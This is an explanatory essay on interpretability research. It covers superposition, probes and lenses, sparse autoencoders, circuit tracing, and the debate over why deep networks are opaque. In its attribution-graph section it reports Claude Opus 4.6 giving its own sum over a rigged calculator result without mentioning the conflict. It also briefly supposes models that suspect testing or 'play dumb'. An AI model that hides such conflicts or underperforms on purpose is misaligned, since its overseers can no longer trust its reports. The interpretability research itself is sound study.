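Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One difficulty is that nobody has a list of a real network's features. They provisionally define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. The definition also prevents anyone from testing the hypothesis simply by counting features.

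Superposition can be tested indirectly. Liu and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, argued from a toy model that loss should fall in proportion to 1/width when superposition is strong. In open-weight language models, they found that it fell roughly as 1/width^0.91. This is encouraging, but the analysis treats every token as a feature and looks only at the output layer, so it provides little evidence about the hidden layers. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

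### Mixed units without superposition

Polysemantic units are weaker evidence for superposition than they might seem, because they can arise when there is plenty of room. Suppose two units store two features as follows:

unit 1 = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂, unit 2 = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both units respond to both features. But the features' directions are at right angles, so adding the units' values and multiplying by 0.71 recovers f₁ exactly, apart from rounding. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while superposition depends on the angles between features.

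In a transformer, the running total that passes from layer to layer has no preferred axes. An engineer could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave the same. So there is little reason to expect its individual units to mean anything, even without superposition. The small network inside each layer, however, applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units.

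*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can, by chance, put several features on the same unit even when there are more units than features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, chance and a shortage of units each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

The cause affects how well the layer can be explained. If the features are only rotated, finding the right axes makes every reading exact. If they are in superposition, they still interfere with each other even after someone has found every direction.

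### How wide a layer has to be

How much interference remains depends on the width of the layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes between storing features as directions and being able to read them with dot products. Suppose there are *n* possible features, at most *k* are active at once, and every reading must be within ε of the true value.

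Older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions are enough to store *n* features, with at most *k* active at once, if they can be recovered by searching for the sparsest combination that fits the activations. Garg and colleagues prove that reading features with dot products requires more dimensions, between roughly (*k*²/log *k*) log(*n*/*k*) and *k*² log *n* if the method must work for every combination of *k* features.

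The square comes from the worst case, in which all the false readings have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than ε/k. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so *d* has to be at least about k²/ε². The logarithm appears because, among so many pairs of directions, some overlap more than usual. Garg and colleagues' lower bound shows that no arrangement can do much better. Adding a constant and a function like *r* to each reading doesn't help much either.

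On a typical input, some false readings are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Their total is then closer to √(k/d), and a width proportional to *k* is enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes this precise. Without other noise, every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

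For a million features, 20 of them active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 3,060 dimensions. Adding another million features would require only about 110 more dimensions, whereas doubling the number active at once would double the number of dimensions.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, find the same gap for the method the toy models use to read features, when each feature is either on or off. The method can identify the active features in almost all random combinations of up to about d/log n features. It is guaranteed to work for every combination only up to about √d features, even with well-chosen directions.

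A method for reading a layer can pass a test on typical inputs and still fail on particular ones. Random combinations of features may also be a poor model of real text. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, which helps when both are present but may make "Christmas in July" harder to read. Someone can also search for inputs that cause failures. In the toy models, vulnerability to small input changes designed to cause errors more than tripled as superposition formed.

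"The direction of a feature" is ambiguous because, as Garg and colleagues point out, the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction in which the network stores it. Suppose a network stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which overlap considerably. Reading "cat" with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so "happy" does not interfere with the reading. With more features than dimensions, choosing separate reading directions cannot remove all interference, but stored directions can still be quite similar without making the readings inaccurate.

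All these results assume the directions are known. In a trained network, researchers first have to estimate them from the activations, as they try to do with sparse autoencoders.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may not be single directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. There is good evidence for the weak version, but the strong one has counterexamples.

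The days of the week are the best-known example of a feature that takes more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent them as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute, for example, which day comes three days after Friday. Moving forward three days out of seven is a turn of about 154 degrees.

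The paper also finds that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, so positions between two days would have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) casts doubt on how far ordinary text uses those positions. The researchers took short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together, and did not systematically move a day around the circle towards its neighbour. This makes the days look more like seven separate features than values of one continuous feature. But a list of seven unrelated directions would still leave out their order, which the models use when they count forward from Friday.

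## What current tools recover from hidden layers, and what they miss

If a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, the most direct way to find it is to label some examples and let an algorithm search. A small classifier that comes out of such a search is called a probe. To build one for past tense, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a language model, saves one layer's activations *h* for each sentence, and labels each sentence "past" or "not past". An algorithm then fits the classifier, which usually has the form

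p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the language model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

High probe accuracy shows that the layer contains the information. Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that it doesn't show that later layers use it. In Network A, the small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, the hidden units have the same values for (1,0) and (0,1), so no probe can tell which input was on. If we add a third hidden unit that copies x₁ and give it an outgoing weight of 0, a probe can read x₁ from the new layer with 100% accuracy, even though the output doesn't depend on that unit.

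A probe with its own hidden layer can also compute "exactly one is on" itself, from the raw inputs x₁ and x₂, before the network has done so. This is a reason to keep probes simple. Probes also find only what somebody thought to label. But they work well for concepts that researchers can name in advance. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool, at detecting concepts.

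### Reading a layer as words

Lenses don't need labeled data. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the activations of an intermediate layer and returns a ranked list of tokens. It works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers may store information along different directions from the final layer, in which case the list is mostly noise.

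The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a correction for each layer, so that the list matches the model's final output as closely as possible. But this rewards the correction for guessing the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when the model is working through intermediate steps without writing them down.

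The paper proposes a Jacobian lens instead. For each layer *l*, it measures how a small change in the activations at token *t* would change the last layer's activations at that token and every later one. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, over prompts and over all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

"Norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. If J_l left its input unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The top-ranked tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

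In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later layers, none of which appeared in the model's text.

To test whether these readings affect the model's answers, the researchers asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport or a country, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens direction for its choice (such as "Soccer") with the direction for another item (such as "Rugby"). The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

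A variation on this experiment quantifies the problem with probes. The researchers took the activations that followed "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which gives about the simplest probe direction one can build. They split this direction into a part that a few lens directions could express, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder that held the rest. Swapping the small part worked in 59% of trials, but swapping the remainder at the same magnitude worked in only 5%. Most of the concept's representation therefore had almost no influence on what the model reported, although it may well matter for other tasks.

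Lenses can also miss information that the model uses. When asked for the next word of a passage that called for the past tense, the model produced a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens readings. It did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The lens finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and tense can shape a sentence without being one of them.

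The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its advantage over the logit lens may depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens won at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small, old models, so the result doesn't refute the findings on Claude, but it is a reason to compare the two lenses before relying on either. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that even a good reading shows which variables are present but little about how the model computed them. For example, the lens shows "nine" and "seven" in the right order but doesn't show the subtraction.

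### Models that describe activations

A list of single words limits what an explanation can express. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes pairs of language models trained to produce sentences instead. One model receives a single token's activations from one layer and writes a few paragraphs about them. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. The loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, so leaving important information out of the text increases the loss.

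This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable mainly because both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on ordinary summaries.

The researchers tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

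The main failure is that descriptions can contain invented claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. But they could check only claims about the input text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested cannot be checked this way.

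The descriptions are still useful as leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

It is less clear whether such tools are more useful than reading the conversation. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which standard tests of models that describe activations could be solved without access to the activations. In another, AI agents predicted a model's behavior under changed conditions no better with such tools than with the transcript alone.

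### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but from a short list of active features instead of a text. It is the main attempt to undo superposition. The autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer:

f_i = r(e_i · h + b_i)

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

Each dictionary entry *i* has a detector e_i, which sets how strongly the entry responds, and a direction d_i of length 1, which it contributes to the rebuilt activations ĥ. The terms b_i and *c* are constants, and *r* turns negative values into zero as before. The loss penalises both inaccurate reconstruction (the first part) and activity (the second part), so most entries stay at zero for any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The entries start without labels, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate an entry and propose one.

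In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, showed that this could work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. (Zero per cent would be no better than always predicting the average activation.) One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although its dictionary was trained only on text.

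Many entries in the bigger dictionaries went unused. In the largest, 65% were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use. The variance that the autoencoder fails to explain, up to 35%, is hard to dismiss as noise because the loss measures distance, and a small component of an activation can have a large effect on the output.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose a single feature is present with strength 1. If the autoencoder assigns it strength *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns 0.9, even though 1 would give a perfect reconstruction.

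The penalty can also hide a feature completely. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for "starts with S" that stays off for the word "short". Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial letter and one for the word, each with strength 1. Two separate entries would rebuild it at a penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them would need a strength of only 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours the combined entry. A detector that relies on the "starts with S" entry will then give a false negative for "short".

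Newer designs avoid the shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest entries for each token. They usually rebuild activations more accurately, but according to Barez and colleagues, this doesn't reliably make them better at practical tasks.

### Would a second dictionary agree?

If the entries were the network's real features, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They counted an entry as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had an entry pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while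 about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer.

The unstable entries matter less than the stable ones, which makes the instability less worrying. They were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable entries from different runs also covered much the same region of the activation space. This suggests that the autoencoders divided the same region differently, much as two people could describe one plane with different pairs of axes.

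Still, an auditor who bases a finding on one entry from one dictionary should check that the entry reappears when the dictionary is retrained. Training for longer doesn't remove the problem, since the share of unstable entries levelled off at about 8%. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty on activity were far more stable, with under 1% of entries unstable, but they explained less of the variance at similar sparsity.

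A plausible label doesn't prove that an entry is real either. Researchers often score labels automatically by testing whether a language model can use them to predict which texts activate the entry. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the entries could still score highly on this test. But their stability across runs collapsed, so retraining revealed a failure that the label scores had missed.

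Entries can also switch off when the wording changes. If a dictionary separates meanings cleanly, "yellow shovel" should activate the entries for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They compared activations only at the noun itself and found that typically 20 to 60% of the entries active for the bare noun switched off.

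It isn't clear that the dictionary causes the loss. The model may process "shovel" differently once it has read "yellow", and in the middle layers about 60% of the lost entries had been active in earlier layers. Either way, one can't read the active entries as a list of the concepts in a phrase. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case where a "refusal" feature that researchers had found in chat data failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

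### Tracing how features affect each other

Some tools recover what a layer contains. To find out how a network turns one layer's contents into the next layer's, researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour.

The basic method is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with values from another input, and measures how the output changes. In Network A, the input (1,1) gives hidden values of 2 and 1 and an output of 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If we replace the second hidden value with its value for (1,0), which is 0, the output becomes 2. The second unit therefore keeps the output at 0 for this input. Patching gives direct evidence that the network uses a component, which probes cannot provide. But in a language model the component might be a whole layer, and a researcher who learns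 that layer 20 matters still knows little about what it does.

Replacement models offer finer detail. Researchers train a sparse dictionary to imitate the small network inside a transformer layer by predicting its output from its input. In the most elaborate version, the cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, a program can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly the active entries, and its edges show how much each entry contributes to others.

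Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to check one of their descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The description suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output.

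A graph like this relies on several approximations. For a single prompt, a replacement model can match the original exactly, but only because researchers copy the attention shares from the original run and add a correction for the dictionary's errors. Because the attention shares are copied, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When researchers relied entirely on the dictionary's reconstructions in an 18-layer model, its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts, according to Barez and colleagues.

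Better dictionaries may raise that figure, but the computation required grows quickly. A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of output directions for every pair of layers it connects, which comes to 171 sets for 18 layers and 5,050 for 100. Training one for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips.

Researchers can test whether a candidate circuit is necessary by disabling it and checking whether the behaviour deteriorates. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input and check whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

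If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, disabling either one alone may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Lee and colleagues add that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and has the same effect as changing some other feature. These problems make it hard to say what result would prove an explanation wrong.

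### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its features overlap less in the first place. In an early attempt, the most active unit in a layer suppressed the others, and more units then had a single meaning. However, the suppressed units still carried many features at low values, which a later normalisation step could amplify, so superposition remained in a less visible form.

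Sparse weights are harder to circumvent. Barez and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who keep only the largest weights in each table after every training step and set the rest to zero. Fewer than 1% of the weights remain, so each unit receives input from only a few others. The circuits for particular tasks become much smaller, and experiments that disable parts of the network confirm that these circuits are necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

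The network also becomes worse at its tasks. Making the sparse network larger can recover some of the lost performance, but training takes far more computation than usual, and it remains difficult to keep the network readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has more than 100 million weights. For now, sparse networks look more useful for studying how networks solve problems than for replacing the models people use.

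### How much of a frontier model is explained

The natural-language descriptions give the highest recent figures for large commercial models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt 60 to 80% of the variance in one layer's activations from the descriptions alone, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Small combinations of the Jacobian lens's directions accounted for much less, never more than 10% of the variance in a layer of Sonnet 4.5.

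Neither number measures the share of the model's processing that people now understand. The lens captures little of the variance, but what it captures has a large influence on what the model reports. Of the three description models, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of whether the text contained known information. Even a perfect reconstruction of a layer would not show how the model computed the layer's contents or what later layers did with them.

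A better measure of an explanation would be whether it can replace the model and produce the same outputs. The closest example is the 18-layer replacement model, which matched the original about half the time. Barez and colleagues list how well such replacement works in large models as an open question.

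## Is depth the cause, or size?

The deep pneumonia network has more layers than the three-multiplier formula, but it also has more parameters (10,601), and either difference could explain why doctors can't read it. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2024 that size is the cause. He considered five properties, and depth wasn't one of them: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, hidden variables with no assigned meaning, and incremental training, in which an algorithm works through the data in small batches.

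Søgaard adds one property at a time to a model that people can already follow, to see whether it becomes opaque. He starts with a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then questions) or a small naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word or finding separately, much like the simple spam filter. He rejects the reverse test, removing a property from a deep network to see whether it becomes clear, because opacity may have several causes. Removing one cause could leave the network opaque, just as shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy if its topic is also hard.

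| Property | Søgaard's test case | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Naive Bayes with a million parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A tree that asks about height and age | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Any small decision tree | No | No |
| Hidden variables | A tree that asks about a compound quantity, such as mass | No | No |
| Incremental training | A one-layer network trained batch by batch | No | Yes, if data order affects the result |

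The argument for size is that a person can hold only so many factors in mind. In a 50-word film review, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, which explains the verdict well enough. At the same rate, a 5,000-word review has 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, too many for anyone to take in. But size doesn't produce training opacity, because each weight comes from a simple count and is still easy to trace to the training data.

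Incremental training can cause training opacity but does not affect inference opacity. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if thousands of updates shaped each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. But if a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network exactly, the two networks would be equally hard to read.

It's less clear what "size" should measure. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves reaches each diagnosis through only 20 yes-or-no questions, so a doctor could explain it to the patient in 20 steps. The tree is still opaque by Søgaard's definition, which concerns why a model gives its outputs *in general*. A patient probably cares more about how many factors affected their own diagnosis.

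### Does it matter whether a model is linear?

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, puts more weight on linearity. A system is "fathomable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and "intelligible" if a person can inspect it piece by piece. A linear model with a million inputs is unfathomable but still intelligible, since only the limits of human memory and attention keep a person from contemplating it whole. Deep networks are neither, because their inputs interact in too many ways to disentangle. They are only "tractable", meaning every step is a definite calculation.

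In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to calling networks black boxes at all, since people designed and built the mechanism. People did design the arithmetic, but the weights come from training.

Søgaard has two replies to Zerilli. First, a nonlinear rule can be one that anyone can follow, such as a rule that labels a prediction "confident" if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Second, engineers can generally translate a deep network into a decision tree, so if networks are always unintelligible, trees should be too.

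The example of the rule is convincing, and Zerilli also classes random forests as intelligible, although they aren't linear. The translation is weaker evidence because the tree can be far bigger than the network. Ten stacked copies of Network A, the small network that checks whether exactly one input is on, have 20 hidden units, but the equivalent tree would need 1,024 branches.

The distinction between linear models and deep networks still has some merit. A person can answer small questions about a large linear model without understanding the whole, which is often impossible with a deep network. In a linear model with a million inputs, a doctor can look up the multiplier for oxygen, and it is the same for every patient. In Network A, the effect of one input depends on the other.

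### Knowing the arithmetic but not what it means

Boge, a philosopher of science, separates opacity about *how* a deep network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned, and argues that the second is distinctive of deep learning. Scientists who write a computer simulation start with concepts of what they are simulating, but in a deep network only the inputs and outputs have meanings at the start. If the network learns an important pattern in the layers between them, scientists may have no concept for it.

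Boge's main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of model to recognise collisions that had produced a certain particle. Shallow networks and decision trees did much better when physicists supplied quantities calculated from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The deep network improved only modestly, apparently because it had already extracted much of this information from the raw measurements. The physicists knew what to look for in this case, but they might not in a search for unknown particles.

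Researchers can sometimes find out what information a network uses without examining its internal workings. Chang and colleagues reweighted simulated collisions so that the distribution of mass was flat and carried no information. In one task, the network could then no longer tell the two kinds of collision apart. In another, it lost this ability only after they also flattened a quantity related to the particles' angles.

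Søgaard answers that if Boge's kind of opacity is unique to deep networks, it can't be inference opacity, which people also attribute to other methods. This seems right, and even a very small model can have Boge's kind without inference opacity. A particle's mass *m* follows from its energy *E* and momentum *p* by m² = E² − p², in units where the speed of light is 1. A model that applied a threshold to this quantity would have one parameter. A physicist in 1880 could have checked every step and still had no idea why the threshold picked out one kind of collision. So Boge has identified a real problem, but it doesn't require a large model or a deep network.

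Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, likewise argues that the limit on scientific understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) suggests building constraints from scientific theory into a network's architecture, so the network can represent its target in a way that generic networks don't.

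### Could the properties matter in combination?

Søgaard also argues against the possibility that the five properties cause opacity together even if most are harmless alone. He says many deep networks lack at least one of them. Some have no nonlinear functions, for example, and others use binary weights. He also points to online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that grow as data arrive. They have hidden variables and learn incrementally, but small ones are easy to follow. He has found no example in the literature of a model that is both small and inference-opaque, so he proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exist, though he admits he can't prove it.

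The random forests don't show whether depth or size causes opacity, because their trees only vote and don't feed into one another. In a deep network, hidden values pass through a nonlinear function and then become the inputs to further hidden values. To test whether this layering itself causes opacity, we need small networks that researchers have tried hard to explain.

Networks trained on modular addition are the best-known candidates. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training example right but failed on most other pairs. It took around 10,000 passes through the data to reach nearly 100% accuracy on those.

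The method they recovered turns addition into rotation. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles, and scores every possible answer *c* by

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, *k* is a frequency and α_k is its weight. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the rest. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores only 1.4.

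The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

The network has about 227,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give. Søgaard regards 50,000 as far too many for a person to follow, so the network isn't small enough to refute him. If anything, it casts doubt on his other claim, that size is sufficient for opacity, because people can now explain this large network with one formula. Søgaard could reply that they can't do so "upon inspection", as his definition requires. Finding the formula took a substantial research project, and the formula is a summary of the network.

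The success has also been hard to repeat. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. One-layer networks without attention use about 56 frequencies for 113 numbers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier method, which uses these waves, is specific to modular addition. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, partly because some have no known formula to look for.

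### A network with 432 parameters

A much smaller network causes more trouble for the hypothesis. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* concentrates on those that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. They take in one number at a time and reuse the same weights at every step:

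h_(t+1) = r(W h_t + w x_t)

Here x_t is the current number, h_t holds the hidden values so far, and *W* and *w* are weights.

The version for two numbers has 10 parameters and makes about one error in 13,000. ARC considers it fully explained. The researchers could even correct it by hand, and in the corrected version the two hidden units measure how far each number exceeds the other, as in Network B. They more or less understand the version for three numbers, which has 32 parameters. The version for ten numbers has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time, but they have failed to explain it. They could describe five of its 16 hidden units, one of which approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that they couldn't interpret. In August, Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully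 interpret" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running examples, at least as precisely as sampling would for the same amount of computation. Søgaard asks only why an input leads to an output. A patient person could work through the 432-parameter network for a single list with about 2,600 multiplications, but the arithmetic wouldn't explain why the network produced that output.

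This looks like a small model that experts can't explain. Søgaard could object that the network applies its weights ten times, so counting its 432 parameters understates the size of the computation. He does treat a long chain of simple nonlinear steps as a form of size. But if that is right, "size" already includes depth, and the hypothesis comes close to the tautology that models are easy to follow when they are small enough to follow. A credit scorecard with 432 lines would be tedious to read, but explaining it wouldn't require a research team.

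ARC's analysis of the smallest network suggests why chaining steps matters so much. ARC explained that network by checking every region of inputs in which it acts as one weighted sum. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so this kind of explanation soon becomes longer than the list of weights.

### Why a wider network can be simpler to describe

More parameters make some questions about a network easier to answer. *Deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, who treat a network much as physicists treat a gas. Physicists can usually predict how a gas behaves from its temperature, pressure and volume, whereas following every molecule would be hopeless. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin look for similar quantities that describe all the networks one design could produce from different random starting weights.

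In a very wide layer with random weights, each unit sums many small contributions, so its value approximately follows a bell curve. The mathematics is simplest for infinite width, and corrections then account for the finite width of real networks. Learning depends heavily on the ratio of depth to width, and a network about as deep as it is wide behaves chaotically. Adding width therefore makes this description more accurate, while adding depth makes it less accurate, although both add parameters.

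A central quantity in this theory is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ_i (∂f(x)/∂θ_i)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_i)

Here *f* is the network's output and the θ_i are its parameters. A small training step on example *x*′ changes the output for *x* by about −η × K(x, x′) × (error on *x*′), where η is the step size. In the earlier training step on the input (1,1), *K* was 14.75, the step size was 0.1 and the error was 0.5, so the predicted change was −0.74. The actual change was −0.73.

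This kind of theory helps engineers choose a network's shape and step sizes, but it doesn't explain individual answers. One reader of *Deep neural networks are not opaque* imagined that the language model GPT-3 had named Geneva as the capital of Switzerland, and asked whether the model contained a false belief or was "just playing dumb". The reader couldn't see how the theory would help answer that, and the post's author largely conceded the point. Networks A and B have the same shape, so a statistical description of that shape applies to both and can't show which one a hospital is using.

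### Shorter explanations are less faithful

If size causes inference opacity, an explanation has to be much smaller than the model. Making a network linear or its weights binary isn't enough to achieve this. Engineers can often delete 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

Søgaard compares the problem to summarising a text. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out most of the story, and a half-page summary even more. In automatic summaries, condensing more freely also tends to introduce more false statements. For a model *f*, the task is to find the explanation *g* with the lowest value of

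D(f, g) + λ × size(g)

*D* measures how far the explanation's outputs differ from the model's, and λ sets how much brevity is worth.

Network A's output depends only on the total of its inputs. Suppose this total is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.083. A two-line rule gives the exact output, which is the total itself if the total is at most 1, and 2 minus the total if it is above 1. For ten stacked copies, an exact list of rules needs 1,024 lines, and a ten-line list is barely more accurate than always guessing 0.5. The stack also has a very short exact description, "apply the rule for Network A ten times, doubling the result between steps", but a person who wants the output still has to do all ten steps.

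The length of the shortest faithful summary therefore depends on the vocabulary. The modular addition network has a short description in terms of waves, but someone first had to think of describing it that way. Following that description also gives slightly better results on the task than the network does, which means the description leaves out part of what causes the network's errors. An auditor may care most about those errors.

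Training opacity is harder to reduce because doing so requires a record of the whole training process. Søgaard estimates that training a network with *n* parameters on *m* batches of data involves at least m × n² interactions. For the deep pneumonia network and 1,000 batches, that minimum is about 110 billion.

### Human experts are opaque too

A network often replaces a human expert, so Søgaard asks whether the expert's decisions were any easier to explain. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose past sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, complains of shallow breathing at night, and Mary diagnoses apnoea. Eric notices her staring at his eyebrows and suspects they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did. Brain scans can detect some thoughts, but they can't show the computation behind a diagnosis.

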